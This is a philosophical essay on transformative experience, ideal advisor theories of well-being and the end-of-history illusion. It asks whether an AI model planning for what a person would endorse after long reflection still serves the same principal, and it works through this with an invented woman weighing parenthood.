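# Transformative experience and whether an idealized self remains the same principal

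## What does it mean to act on what a person would endorse after reflection?

A principal is a person on whose behalf an agent acts. A client is her lawyer's principal, and someone who asks an AI system to book a flight is the system's principal for that task. Good agents do not always follow instructions literally, since a principal may have her facts wrong or may have thought too little about the matter. Philosophers since at least Henry Sidgwick in the nineteenth century have considered asking instead what the person would want if she knew more and reasoned better. But learning and reasoning can change what a person cares about. If they change it enough, it becomes unclear whether the wiser person is still the one the agent set out to serve.

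A similar problem arises with transformative experiences, a notion that the philosopher L. A. Paul put into its present form in 2014. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* entry, such an experience teaches a person what it is like, which she could not have known without having it. It also changes her core preferences, the lasting wants and commitments that guide her life. Paul's main example is having a child. Other candidates include religious conversion and gaining or losing a sense such as hearing.

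Take an invented person, Mara. She is thirty-two, she prizes her independence, and she may have a child. She asks an AI assistant to plan her next twenty years and gives it a standard to plan by: "what I would endorse if I had thought it through". By endorsement she means approval of an aim or outcome as one she stands behind, as opposed to a passing want. (A man who is trying to quit smoking may want a cigarette without endorsing his smoking it.)

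The instruction is sensible but harder to follow than it looks, because the thinking might change Mara, as might having the child. "If I had thought it through" could mean an afternoon with a notebook, or the equivalent of a thousand years spent studying every way of living open to her. Suppose that after the thousand years she would care little for independence and would regard her earlier attachment to it as a phase. Should the assistant plan for that Mara?

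At least one AI developer already uses a standard like Mara's, on a small scale. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues), which the AI company Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses in training its Claude models, defines principals as those whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. Claude should attend to a principal's immediate desires and the goals behind them, respect a user's right to decide matters within their own life, and give weight to their long-term flourishing. Users' reliance on Claude is acceptable if it is the kind "a person would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it. Deciding that takes only a moment's reflection and doesn't change the person, whereas Mara has asked for far more reflection.

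### Why anyone idealizes

The simplest theory of a person's good, that it consists in whatever she wants, fails because people can want things that are bad for them. Luke Muehlhauser and a pseudonymous co-author, crazy88, describe a person who wants to drink from the glass on the table because she thinks it holds water, when it holds bleach. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, points out that a person may desperately want to marry her high-school sweetheart although they are incompatible and the marriage would fail. She may also have no desire for something that she would love if she tried it, such as pineapple she has never tasted. Whatever Mara now feels about having a child could be wrong in either way.

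Railton (1986) argues in *Moral Realism* that wants often reflect ignorance, confusion or lack of consideration, as people find out in hindsight. On his account, a person's wanting something does little to recommend it as part of her good if, knowing it better, she would wish she had never sought it.

To idealize a person is to imagine a version of her, her idealized self, with better information, better reasoning or closer acquaintance with the lives she might lead. How much to improve her is a choice, and Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, traces how the requirements grow. First, she needs full information about the thing she wants and what would follow from getting it. Philosophers often add information about the alternatives. She also needs the capacity to understand all this information. Even that is not enough for a choice between two films, because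 she also needs to know how each film would affect her, and only someone who has seen them knows that. So she needs experience as well. By the end, the idealized self knows everything about every life available to the person, has the intellect to absorb it, has lived through all of those lives, and makes no mistakes in fitting means to ends. Each addition addresses a real shortcoming but also makes the idealized self a little less like the original person.

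### An advisor for the actual person

An ideal advisor theory holds that what is good for a person is what her idealized self would want for her as she actually is. Norlin (1995), in *Review of "Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good"*, states the view simply, saying that to ask what is good for me is to ask what my fully informed self would have me pursue.

Railton's formulation is the one most later writers discuss. He imagines giving an actual person, A, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and full knowledge of his own body and psychology, his capacities, his circumstances and his history. A becomes A+, who also reasons without error about how to reach his ends. We find A's good by asking what A+ would want A to want, or to seek, if A+ were to find himself in A's actual condition and circumstances.

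Railton illustrates this with Lonnie, a traveler in a foreign country who feels miserable and homesick and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, though he can't tell this from how he feels, and milk would make him worse because it is hard to digest. Lonnie-Plus, the fully informed version of Lonnie, knows this. He also knows that clear fluids would soon help, even with the homesickness, and how unappealing Lonnie would find them. Taking everything into account, he would want Lonnie to want the clear fluids. On Railton's account, the milk is therefore not desirable for Lonnie, even though he desires it.

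Asking A+ for advice is better than copying what he wants for himself, because he and A have different needs. Muehlhauser and crazy88 point out that a person who wants to see a film has good reason to look up when it starts, while her fully informed self already knows and has no need to. Railton makes the same point about knowledge in general: A+ has all the information, so he wants no more, but he might well want A to want more. Shemmer's example is an uneducated laborer whose informed self has learned mathematics and enjoys proving difficult theorems. That self's desire for hard problems has little bearing on what would make the laborer's life go well. Similarly, an idealized Mara who had lived through many imagined lives as a mother might long for a large family. Railton's question is what this idealized Mara would want for the actual Mara, given the temperament and circumstances she has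 at thirty-two.

The shift to advice assumes that the idealized self wishes its ordinary counterpart well. Shemmer draws a comparison with John, who wants his neighbor to clean their shared path more often. John wants this for his own benefit, so his wish shows nothing about what is good for the neighbor. The theory needs a reason to think an idealized self's wishes for its ordinary counterpart would be any kinder. Its defenders rely on people having some good will toward themselves. They cannot build benevolence into their definition of well-being, because being benevolent means promoting someone's well-being, and the definition would be circular. The theory therefore depends heavily on the advisor being, in some sense, the person it advises.

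Railton also noticed that giving someone the knowledge and powers of A+ may disturb his psychology and so change the interests that the exercise was meant to reveal. He compares this to how merely asking people about their preferences can shift their answers, and he concludes that the problem calls for caution but is not sufficient ground for skepticism. That seems right for a choice about a glass of milk, but whether it is right for a choice about twenty years of a life depends on how large the disturbance is.

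### Making something good, or showing that it is

People appeal to an idealized self in two ways, and they do not always say which they have in mind. In the constitutive use, the idealized self's attitudes make something good for the person. Idealizing subjectivism, for example, holds that things have value for a person because her idealized self would value them. Someone who thinks that values exist independently of anyone's attitudes could also expect a fully informed person to value the right things, but would say that she values them because they are valuable. In the evidential use, the idealized self's attitudes are evidence of what is good for the person, as a good doctor's opinion is evidence of what is wrong with a patient.

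The philosopher David Enoch, to whom Sobel is replying, illustrates the difference with a watch. It makes sense to charge the battery and clean the mechanism because there is a correct time, which the watch may get wrong. If the watch's reading determined the correct time, every reading would be right, and we would lose this reason to repair it. Similarly, someone who believes that wanting things makes them good has no obvious reason to improve their wants first.

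Sobel answers that idealization gives a person an accurate idea of what each option would be like, so that her desire responds to the option itself rather than a false picture of it. Someone who wants to find her favorite ice cream may rinse her mouth between flavors without supposing that some flavor is best apart from her own liking. This answer seems good when idealization only supplies knowledge, but it less clearly works when gaining that knowledge changes her tastes.

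Railton's own theory relies on an advisor, but it is not straightforwardly constitutive. He holds that clear fluids are good for Lonnie because of Lonnie's dehydration, his present tastes, and the tastes he could acquire. These facts explain why Lonnie-Plus would want him to drink the fluids, not the reverse. Nearly forty years later, in *An Objection to Railton’s Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, Zhuang also takes the account to rest on natural facts that are independent of anyone's opinion, but argues against it.

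What a person would endorse after reflection can be used either to define her good or to find out what it is. According to crazy88 and Muehlhauser, a definition has to give a clear and plausible answer in every case, whereas a method for finding out need only be reasonably accurate. They draw the distinction while discussing coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that an AI act on what people would want if they knew more and had developed further.

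If the reflected Mara's endorsement constitutes Mara's good, then it matters a great deal that the endorsement is really Mara's, and the assistant has no further standard by which to find it mistaken. If the endorsement is only evidence of her good, the assistant can learn from it even if the reflected Mara counts as somebody else, just as a doctor can judge what is good for a patient without being that patient. The assistant would then weigh the predicted endorsement against other evidence, including what Mara says now.

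### Three questions inside "is it still me?"

If Mara were told that long reflection would make her stop caring about independence, she might protest that the person at the end of it would not be her. She could mean any of three things.

She could be talking about numerical identity, which means being one and the same individual. Someone who points to a child in an old class photograph and says "that's me" is making a claim of this sort. Philosophers disagree about what makes such claims true, particularly whether it is a matter of body or of mind. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* entry warns against assuming that all talk of being the same person concerns numerical identity. When people say that a friend is no longer the same person, they normally take for granted that the friend still exists and mean that she has changed in some important way. A woman who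 says that she became a different person when her daughter was born would normally mean this too.

That woman's practical identity has changed, meaning the commitments, traits and outlook that make her who she is in her own eyes. *«Practical Identity» and Morality According to Korsgaard* quotes the philosopher Christine Korsgaard's definition of practical identity as "the description under which you value yourself". Mara values herself as an independent person, so losing that would change her practical identity even if she plainly survived. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar proposal by the philosopher Chan, that a person may remain metaphysically the same through a transformation while her practical identity changes.

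Or Mara could be denying that the reflected self has standing to speak for her, where having standing means that its approval should count as hers when someone acts on her behalf. Standing and numerical identity can each exist without the other. A lawyer with power of attorney is a different individual from her client and can speak for her. Mara at the age of ten was numerically the same individual as Mara now, but nobody would let the ten-year-old's wishes settle where the adult should live. The philosopher Connie Rosati, whose argument Shemmer discusses, allows that a person may say of her fully informed self that it is "not really her". But Rosati thinks the informed self can have authority without being the same person in the ordinary sense, as long as its standpoint addresses the concerns that led the person to look for better information.

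Derek Parfit's story of a young Russian shows how much standing can matter to someone. The young man is a socialist who will one day inherit a fortune, and he fears that he will then lose his ideals. He tells his wife that if he does, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. He would presumably still be alive and living with her, so he seems to be denying in advance that the rich man he becomes can speak for him.

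### The argument in steps

The case against taking Mara's instruction at face value runs as follows.

1. Some experiences transform a person: they teach her what she could not have known without them, and they change her core preferences.
2. Reflection that is long and thorough enough may transform her too.
3. If it does, the idealized self at the end of the reflection may be someone other than the person who began it.
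4. An AI that follows the idealized self's endorsement may then serve the wrong principal.

The argument depends heavily on the phrase "someone other", which can mean different things. If it means a numerically different individual, the argument needs the strong claim that Mara could cease to exist by thinking. If it means a person with a different practical identity, the claim is much easier to accept, because people change in that way over an ordinary life. But the conclusion then needs another premise, that a self whose practical identity has changed enough loses its standing to speak for the person it came from. The young Russian would accept that premise, but a mother who is glad that she had her daughter, and who thinks her younger self would have been foolish to refuse, probably would not.

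## Why can a person not foresee how some experiences will change her?

The argument about Mara begins from the claim that some experiences transform people. If she could work out beforehand how having a child would change her, she could weigh those changes like any other consequence. The philosophers who made transformative experience a topic think she cannot, partly because nobody knows what such an experience is like until she has had it, and partly because the experience may alter the preferences by which she would judge it.

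### Big decisions

Edna Ullmann-Margalit worked out much of the second reason about thirty years before Paul's book appeared. In *Opting*, she compares decision theory, the formal study of rational choice, to Newtonian physics, which works for objects of middling size but not for the very small or the very large. In the usual form of decision theory, a person multiplies the value of each possible outcome of an option by that outcome's probability, adds up the results to get the option's expected value, and takes the option with the highest total. This suits a medium-sized decision such as planning the week's groceries, an example from Oxford University Press's *Transformative choice and “Big Decisions”* (2021). It is no use for choosing among identical boxes of corn flakes, where the shopper has no reason to prefer one and simply picks.

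Ullmann-Margalit calls a decision "big" if it is likely to transform the person's beliefs and values, it is irrevocable, she knows both of these things when she makes it, and she goes on measuring her life against the option she rejected. Edward VIII's decision to give up the throne for the woman he loved may be an example. Other people drift into a career or a marriage by small steps, and see only in retrospect how much they were deciding.

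Ullmann-Margalit thinks that a big decision alters too many of a person's beliefs and values at once, along with the connections between them, for anyone to work out the new set from the old. She compares it to a gestalt switch (the sudden change when a drawing of a vase comes to look like two faces). Afterwards the person judges what is rational on a new basis, which she could not have known beforehand. Other changes of mind are often predictable. If Mara learned that her rent was about to double, she would revise many of her plans, but she could say today roughly what the revisions would be.

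Ullmann-Margalit suggests breaking the decision into small, reversible steps where possible. A woman can live with a man before marrying him, and an academic can teach abroad for a term before accepting a permanent post there. Mara does not have this option, because nobody can have a child on a trial basis.

In a note to a later version of *Big Decisions*, Ullmann-Margalit (2006) describes a man who hesitated to have children because his friends had all become boring when they had theirs. He eventually had a child, became boring as he had feared, and was happy. He had foreseen the change quite accurately, but he had no way to decide whether his earlier or his later opinion of it should count. Changing preferences can therefore make a choice difficult even for someone with good foresight.

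### What only experience can teach

Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, takes up Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. Mary has learned every scientific fact about color and vision from black-and-white books and television, but she learns what seeing red is like only when she leaves the room and sees something red. Jackson was arguing about whether the physical facts are all the facts. Paul needs just the more modest claim that, in practice, some knowledge comes only through experience. An experience that supplies such knowledge is epistemically transformative.

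Paul then argues that because Mary does not know what red looks like, she does not know whether seeing it will delight or frighten her, or how strongly. Paul concludes that Mary cannot know what value the experience will have for her. Much of the argument rests on this inference from not knowing what an experience is like to not knowing its value, and Paul's critics concentrate on it.

Many epistemically transformative experiences matter little. Tasting Vegemite for the first time teaches someone what it tastes like but rarely changes her life. An experience is personally transformative when it changes someone's point of view and core preferences. Paul's best-known example, from her 2014 book, is becoming a vampire. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, quote a passage in which a new vampire who had expected to live on chicken blood cannot stand it and craves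 human blood, which respectable vampires avoid. A drink that disgusts someone now might seem better than the finest wine once she is a vampire. Suppose her vampire friends all tell her they love their new lives. Their testimony is real evidence that she would be happy too, but they are judging by vampire tastes.

Paul thinks having a first child is transformative in both ways for most people. Pregnancy, birth, exhaustion, hormonal changes and the sight and touch of the newborn together create an experience unlike any the parent has had before, and it may replace her priorities with new ones.

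Paul argues that people in modern Western societies usually decide whether to have a child by imagining what it would be like for them, and that someone who has never had a child cannot choose rationally in this way. A rational choice of this kind requires at least a rough value for each outcome, and that value depends largely on what it would be like to live through it. She cannot know what having a child would be like, so she cannot give it even a rough value. Her choice is therefore not rational, whether she decides to have a child or to stay childless.

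This does not mean that people should avoid having children. Paul notes that in the past people often had children because they needed an heir or more help on the farm, and her argument does not challenge such reasons. She also allows that someone who imagines parenthood may happen to guess its value correctly.

A person who undergoes only one kind of transformation still has some basis for predicting how she will judge the experience. A visitor to Australia who has never tried Vegemite can expect her likes and dislikes to stay much the same after she tastes it. The man who feared becoming boring knew roughly which preferences he would acquire. But when an experience transforms a person in both ways, she can neither imagine it beforehand nor rely on her present preferences to predict how she will judge it.

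### Mara's missing number

Suppose that Mara puts the value of staying childless at 4, on whatever scale she likes. She thinks there is a 0.2 chance that parenthood would go badly, which she values at −5, and a 0.8 chance that it would go well, with a value of *v*. The expected value of parenthood is then

0.2 × (−5) + 0.8 × *v* = 0.8*v* − 1.

Parenthood is the better choice only if 0.8*v* − 1 is greater than 4, so *v* must exceed 6.25. If *v* is 6, parenthood comes to 3.8 and Mara should stay childless, but if *v* is 7, it comes to 4.6 and she should have the child. The decision therefore depends on *v*, and if Paul is right, Mara cannot find *v* by imagining herself as a mother. Paul (2019) describes this gap in *Reply to Symposiasts* as "a hole where we’d normally plug in the value".

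Decision theorists' other rules for people who lack information mostly help someone who knows the values of the outcomes but not their probabilities. Under the maximin rule, a person takes the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Mara would stay childless, because −5 is worse than 4. Under maximax, she would take the option with the best possible outcome. She would have the child if *v* were above 4, so she would still need to know *v*. Maximin avoids this problem only because the example gave her the −5. She has never lived through parenthood going badly either, so she has no better source for that number than for *v*.

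Her preferences may also change, and then *v* depends on who is judging. Mara as she is now might rate a successful life as a mother at 2, because it leaves so little room for independence, while the mother she would become might rate the same life at 9. The first figure makes parenthood worth 0.6 and the second makes it worth 6.2. The mother might also disagree that the childless life was worth 4. Mara could not work out which figure to use just by imagining motherhood better. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has proposed a method for this problem that weighs present and future preferences together.

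### Could she find the number another way?

Elizabeth Harman and Meena Krishnamurthy think that Mara may already have had experiences similar enough to parenthood. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Harman's examples are caring for a much younger sibling and watching a close friend become a parent, and Krishnamurthy's argument extends to babysitting and even raising a cat. Paul replied that Harman may have known what parenthood was like, but in that case it did not transform her, because an earlier experience already had. This reply makes it true by definition that nobody can foresee a transformative experience, and it leaves open how many people parenthood transforms. If Mara brought up her little brother, Paul's argument may not apply to her.

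Sharadin (2015) starts instead from facts that are not about feelings. Parents usually lose sleep and money, and what parenthood feels like depends partly on such facts. Anyone who has been short of both therefore already knows something about what it feels like, and Sharadin thinks reasonable expectations of this kind are enough for a rational choice. Paul's answer, as Villiger (2024) explains it in *Transformative Experience*, is that the unknown part of the value may far outweigh the known part. Suppose Mara knows that the lost sleep and money would take 3 off the value of parenthood even if it went well. For parenthood to be the better choice, everything else about it would then have to be worth more than 9.25, and she still does not know how much that is worth. Paul's answer is a good one if the unknown part could have any value, but a great many parents have described their lives, and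 their descriptions surely put some limits on it.

Amy Kind holds that imagining a transformative experience differs only in degree from imagining an ordinary one. Someone who can picture her first evening of babysitting can build on that to imagine parenthood, and people with better imaginations will get further. Nomy Arpaly blames "crappy" imaginations. People overlook details, so someone picturing a giraffe drinking coffee may not realize that the coffee would be cold by the time it reached the giraffe's stomach. They also trust their own imagination so much that they ignore what others tell them. On both accounts, Mara's ignorance is real but not inevitable.

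Paul's article already accepts part of this, since it grants that finding the values is possible in principle and says only that people can't do it in realistic circumstances. Mara has to decide within a few years, with the imagination she has. However, Villiger cites a 2022 meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli, which found that people forecast their feelings about transformative outcomes no less accurately than their feelings about familiar ones. This counts against the idea that imagination fails in some special way here, although forecasting how one will feel is not the same as forecasting what one will care about.

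Dougherty and colleagues make the strongest objection to Paul's original argument. They accept that Mary and Mara cannot know what the new experience is like, but deny that this matters. They describe a funfair attraction, the Mystery Closet, which gives customers an experience almost none of them has had before. Thousands have tried it, all of them say they greatly valued it, and entry is free. Mary has no idea what happens inside, yet she has excellent reason to go in. Similarly, people who have never been tortured know enough to avoid it. Behavior can also be evidence. Nobody knows what it is like to be a dog, but a dog racing about on a beach is plainly enjoying himself.

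Mary can also use mixed reports. If half the people who taste durian quite like it and half find it slightly nauseating, she can give each result a probability of 0.5. Dougherty and colleagues suspect that Paul's examples persuade people by conflating two kinds of ignorance. Mary does not know what seeing red is like, and she also does not know whether she will find it frightening or satisfying. Decision theory is designed to handle the second kind, uncertainty about which outcome will occur. They add that Paul's argument, if it worked, would rule out far too many choices. Accepting a first date might lead to parenthood one day, so someone who could not put a value on parenthood could not rationally accept the date.

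In correspondence with Dougherty and colleagues, Paul agreed that relying on other people's reports is rational in the closet and durian cases. But she replied that people differ widely in how they value many transformative experiences, which makes their reports a poor guide. She has also objected to deciding this way at all. She imagines Anne, who has always thought that a child would make her miserable but has one simply because statistics indicate that she will be better off. Paul finds this bizarre. Dougherty and colleagues do not, because in their view Anne has merely learned from other parents that her expectation was probably wrong.

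According to Marcus Arvan's entry in the *International Encyclopedia of Ethics* (2020), Paul, unlike Ullmann-Margalit, accepts that statistics can make a transformative choice rational. She thinks such a choice lacks authenticity, because Anne would not be acting on her own grasp of what the life would be like for her.

Dougherty and colleagues seem to be right about rationality. If mothers who had been much like Mara at thirty-two reported lives worth about 7 on her scale, she could use 7 for *v* without imagining anything, and her AI assistant could gather the reports for her. But motherhood would already have shaped those women's preferences, so Mara would learn what being a mother is worth to mothers, which is not quite what someone who prizes independence wants to know.

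She would also need to know that those women were like her in the ways that matter, and Sarah Moss's argument on this point supports Paul. Suppose half of the people who go through childbirth call it miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who plans to decline one, or who hasn't decided, does not know that her own chance is a half. Mara's figure of 0.8 is open to the same doubt. Among people who prize independence as much as she does, the chance of parenthood going well might be only 0.4, and then *v* would have to exceed 17.5 instead of 6.25. People often don't know which traits affect how a transformative experience turns out. This gives Mara good reason to be wary of averages, but it doesn't restore Paul's claim that the choice cannot be rational, because Moss's argument is about knowledge, and people can bet sensibly without knowledge.

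Paul proposes basing the choice on the value of discovery. Mara cannot know what motherhood would be like, but she can know whether she wants to discover that and who she would become. Villiger collects objections to this proposal. One is that if the unknown value of parenthood can outweigh the known burden of lost sleep, it should also be able to outweigh the value of discovery. Another is that wanting discovery does not help someone choose between two transformative options, such as having a child and emigrating.

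*Choosing to be changed*, a critique more sympathetic to Paul, suggests that people consult the commitments they already have. Julia, a doctor in a small English town, is deciding whether to volunteer in a hospital in war-torn Syria. She values helping people in need, which gives her a reason to go without having to imagine what it would be like there. Many people may already decide like this. Arvan cites a study by Reuter and Messerli in which what an outcome would feel like played only a minor role in people's decisions. Mara could reason in the same way from her independence and stay childless. She would then be deciding entirely by her current preferences, which is a strange result for someone who asked for a plan she would endorse after thinking it through.

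### Do people's values really change?

So far the claim that parenthood changes core preferences has rested on examples and common experience. The survey research Paul cites is about how parents feel. On average, parents with children at home report lower life satisfaction by many measures, while parents whose children have grown up and left report about as much as people who never had children. The sociologist Robin Simon analyzed survey data and found no group of parents, whatever their income, marital status, gender, race or education, with higher emotional well-being than non-parents. Other results are more mixed, and in one study fathers were more satisfied with their lives but mothers were not.

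These figures measure differences in mood and satisfaction, and provide almost no evidence about core preferences. An exhausted father may be less happy than before but care about exactly the same things, while a mother may be as satisfied as before even though she has rebuilt her life around her daughter. The figures also compare parents with other people, who may have wanted different things from the start. Paul says in a note that having a child can change a person's preferences, making her value being a parent, and that sociological evidence supports this, but she does not cite the evidence. To test the claim, researchers would have to measure the same people's values before and after a first birth, and compare any change with changes over the same years in similar people who stayed childless.

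Religious conversion seems a clearer case because converts often say that their values changed completely, but their reports are doubtful evidence of what they used to care about. Ullmann-Margalit, who refers readers to William James's case histories and to the memoirs of people who embraced communism and later left it, observes that converts typically come to see their previous lives as wrong or wicked. Counting changes of religion would not be much better. Ullmann-Margalit does not regard Gustav Mahler's change of religion as a conversion in her sense, because he became a Christian to remove an obstacle to his career.

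Cardiff University's *Choosing for changing selves I* reports work by the social psychologist Anat Bardi suggesting that emigrants' values move towards those of the society they join. This is closer to a change in core preferences than anything in the well-being surveys. But an emigrant could partly foresee it by finding out what people care about in the country she is moving to, so evidence that people's values change does not show that they could not have predicted the change.

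### How much people expect to change

In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 about how much they had changed or expected to change. In the study most relevant to core preferences, 2,717 adults rated how important ten basic values, such as security, success and hedonism, were to them. Some then answered as they would have ten years earlier, and others as they expected to in ten years. The researchers compared, for example, what thirty-year-olds predicted for the next decade with what forty-year-olds remembered of that decade of life. At every age, people predicted less change than those ten years older recalled. The gap was wider for values (a regression coefficient of 0.46) than for personality (0.14) or for preferences such as favorite foods and hobbies (0.19).

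The mistake can lead people to overpay. In a smaller experiment with 170 people, one group would pay $129 on average to see their current favorite band in ten years, while another would pay only $80 for a concert in the coming week by the band that had been their favorite ten years before.

The obvious weakness of this evidence is that the forty-year-olds may have remembered more change than occurred. Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objected that the effect would be easier to believe if the researchers had measured actual change. For personality, Quoidbach and colleagues could check memory against a separate survey that had tested 3,808 American adults twice, about ten years apart. On a measure where a higher number means less change, actual change was 0.52, remembered change 0.51 and predicted change 0.65. People seemed to remember about the right amount of change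 and to predict too little. The researchers had no such check for values, where the gap between remembered and predicted change was widest.

Another innocent explanation is that people may expect to change without knowing in which direction. If Mara has no idea whether her attachment to independence will grow or fade, her best single guess may be that it will stay the same. She would then appear to predict no change while expecting a good deal of it. Quoidbach and colleagues tried to address this by asking 1,163 people simply how much they had changed "as a person" in the last ten years and how much they would change in the next ten. People again predicted less change than those ten years older remembered, but this comparison also relied on memory.

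Harris and Busseri (2019), in *Is there an ‘end of history illusion’ for life satisfaction?*, avoided relying on people's memories by following 2,390 American adults through three surveys about nine years apart and comparing the life satisfaction they predicted with what they later reported. Some 38 percent predicted the change in their satisfaction accurately, 36 percent expected too little change and 26 percent expected too much. The paper concludes that most people were either accurate or expected too much change, but its figures also show that expecting too little was the more common error.

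Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020), in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, reanalyzed data from the same surveys and found that people did underestimate how much their satisfaction would change. They explained that the group average had stayed steady because some people's rises canceled out other people's falls. Busseri and Harris (2020) replied, again describing their findings as contrary to the illusion. Quoidbach and colleagues have the stronger case on the amount of individual change, though some of the measured change must be noise, since a person's answer depends partly on the day she gives it. The whole dispute is about satisfaction, so it cannot settle whether people underestimate changes in their values.

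Even if they do, these studies covered change over an ordinary decade and did not single out people who had just had a child or found a religion. Mara could correct for the illusion by assuming that she will change more than she expects. But she still would not know in which direction, and her plan for the next twenty years depends on that.

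## Does long reflection change a person in the same way?

Having a child, emigrating and joining a religion are outward actions, but Mara asked for a plan based on her own thinking. People often turn to thinking to protect themselves from changes they would regret. If thinking can also transform her, the standard she gave the assistant raises the same difficulty as the choice she wanted help with.

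Paul's account supplies three tests: new acquaintance, changed core preferences, and a change that the person could not foresee. An afternoon with a notebook will rarely pass any of these tests. Years of study and argument might, and so might the far longer reflection that goes into an idealized self. (If the reflection includes living through other lives, it contains transformative experiences by design. The open question is about reflection that stays in the armchair.)

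### What study can acquaint a person with

Mary's case suggests that armchair reflection does not acquaint a person with a new kind of experience, since even centuries more reading in her black-and-white room would not have taught her what red looks like.

But study can give people more than facts. *Transformative Education* (Paul and Quiggin 2021) describes a successful university education as a conceptual revolution in an individual. The Stanford Humanities Center quotes the authors' view that this kind of learning "expands the psychological capacities of the individual", and that changes in values and preferences can follow. For instance, a student who has learned some statistics cannot easily go back to reading about miracle cures as she used to. Still, a friend could have told her fairly accurately what the course would do for her, so it is doubtful that new concepts alone amount to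 acquaintance in Paul's sense.

*On Socrates' Project of Philosophical Conversion* (Stump 2020) offers a better candidate. An argument can easily show someone a better way to get what she already wants, but it is harder to see how one could give her a new ultimate end, something she wants for itself and above everything else. Socrates claimed to be attempting this when he urged Athenians to care more for their souls than for money or reputation. Yet Plato never clearly shows him changing anyone's way of life by the end of a dialogue, and many scholars conclude that he failed.

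Stump thinks they have misunderstood the method. Socrates first persuades an ambitious young man that philosophy will help his career. The young man takes it up for that reason and discovers a new pleasure in it, which can rearrange his beliefs about what matters most. The arguments of the later stage are meant to cause this experience, so they do not have to convince him of anything. Stump's modern example is a student who takes a philosophy course to prepare for a career in law. By the end, she wants wisdom for its own sake, for reasons she cannot fully put into words.

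That student's experience in the classroom passes all three of Paul's tests. Stump is interpreting Plato and adding a familiar anecdote, so the example shows how reflection could transform someone, but not how often it does. If Stump is right, something other than reasons changed the student, even though she had reasons for enrolling. This should worry anyone who thinks reflection is safe because it works through reasons.

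Imagining a big change can also change a person. In *The Paradox of Empathy*, Paul retells the story of Ulysses so that the Sirens' song no longer wrecks ships. Those who have heard it say that it put them in touch with a deep truth, while those who have not think that the listeners have lost their judgment, and nobody can tell from outside who is right. Ulysses wants to hear the song but fears that ordinary life would never satisfy him again. He cannot safely find out by imagining the song accurately, because that would change him just as hearing it would.

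Paul thinks a religious skeptic who refuses to try seeing the world as a believer does may have a similar fear. The skeptic is afraid of becoming someone who would count things as evidence for God that he now thinks aren't evidence, not of meeting good evidence.

This argument is in some tension with Paul's better-known claim that people cannot imagine transformative experiences before having them. If Ulysses cannot imagine the song properly, trying to will teach him little and probably do him no harm. The more accurately a person can imagine an experience, the greater the danger. On the bus home, Mara can daydream about having a daughter and arrive much the same woman. An idealized Mara with a perfect imagination could hardly consider motherhood without going through something very like it. Making the reflection more ideal therefore makes it more like a transformative experience.

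### When reasons do the work

Defenders of reflection can reply that Stump's student and Paul's Ulysses are special cases. Hormones and lack of sleep will change a new mother whether or not she has a reason to change, whereas a good argument changes a person by showing her a reason.

Schwenkler, in *Risking Belief*, examines this reply as it applies to beliefs. He defines a conversion as replacing a commitment about how the world is, one central to a person's outlook or way of life, with a very different one. He assumes that people can convert through the proper use of reason, but the prospect is still puzzling. Suppose a woman who believes it is wrong to eat meat hears of an argument that would probably change her mind. She now thinks the belief she would come away with is false, but after converting she would think she had corrected a mistake, so it is unclear whether she should listen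 to the argument.

Schwenkler rejects any blanket policy for handling challenges to one's beliefs, because someone who avoids them all will learn nothing and someone who welcomes them all forgets how often bad arguments look good. Listening cautiously helps less than a person might hope, since her caution can lapse and she would be testing the argument against the beliefs it threatens.

Schwenkler's own answer depends on what a person knows. A researcher who knows that an extremist ideology is false can reasonably limit her exposure to it. A man who merely believes that the news is propaganda isn't justified in avoiding it, even if he happens to be right about some of it. Where people lack knowledge, Schwenkler says, they should welcome a conversion to the extent that it results from ways of learning how things are. These include philosophical argument but not the pressure of a manipulative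 cult, even if the cult's doctrines are true.

This is a good answer about the age of the Earth, which is one of Schwenkler's examples, but it is harder to apply to how much independence matters. Schwenkler confines himself to beliefs, and remarks that they are not subjective in the way that at least some preferences are. If independence has a certain worth for Mara whatever she thinks of it, then reflection may be a way of learning that worth, and his test carries over. If it has worth for her only because she cares about it, argument can still correct her picture of an independent life, by making her think about being alone at seventy, for instance. But once she has the facts straight and still has to decide how much they matter to her, she may have nothing further to learn. The reply that reflection answers to reasons therefore covers part of the process, and possibly not the part that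 worries her. (Whether the rest would develop her values or replace them needs tests of its own.)

### Small steps

Reflection can be stopped partway, unlike parenthood. Mara could read and argue for a month, then ask herself whether she likes how she is changing. This looks like the small, reversible step that Ullmann-Margalit recommends for big decisions.

Love shows why the safeguard is weaker than it looks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following Paul, describes a relationship that begins with a smile at a new acquaintance and leads to coffee and then dinner. None of these steps is transformative, but decades later the person finds that her preferences, projects and way of seeing the world have all changed, and that she could not have imagined the life she now shares.

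Reflection could change a person in the same way. Suppose each month of study reduces the weight Mara gives to independence by one percent. She would not notice a change that small. After a year the weight would be 0.99¹², or about 89 percent, of its original value, and after twenty years it would be 0.99²⁴⁰, or about 9 percent.

She could pause every month and approve of the latest step, but each time a slightly different Mara would be approving it. By the tenth year, the Mara checking whether the changes had gone too far would have less than a third of her original attachment. She could guard against this by writing down at the start what she cares about and comparing each later position with it, though this would work only if the later Mara still thought the document mattered.

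Paul's tests don't require a transformation to be sudden or unwanted. Liberti, in *On Radical Moral Change*, classifies deep changes in people's values by whether they are abrupt or gradual, whether the person pursues or receives them, and whether they reach core or only peripheral commitments. The conversions Liberti takes from the philosopher Kristján Kristjánsson are abrupt and emotional, and a chance event usually triggers them. Long reflection is normally gradual and deliberate, but it can also reach core commitments, which matters most to Mara.

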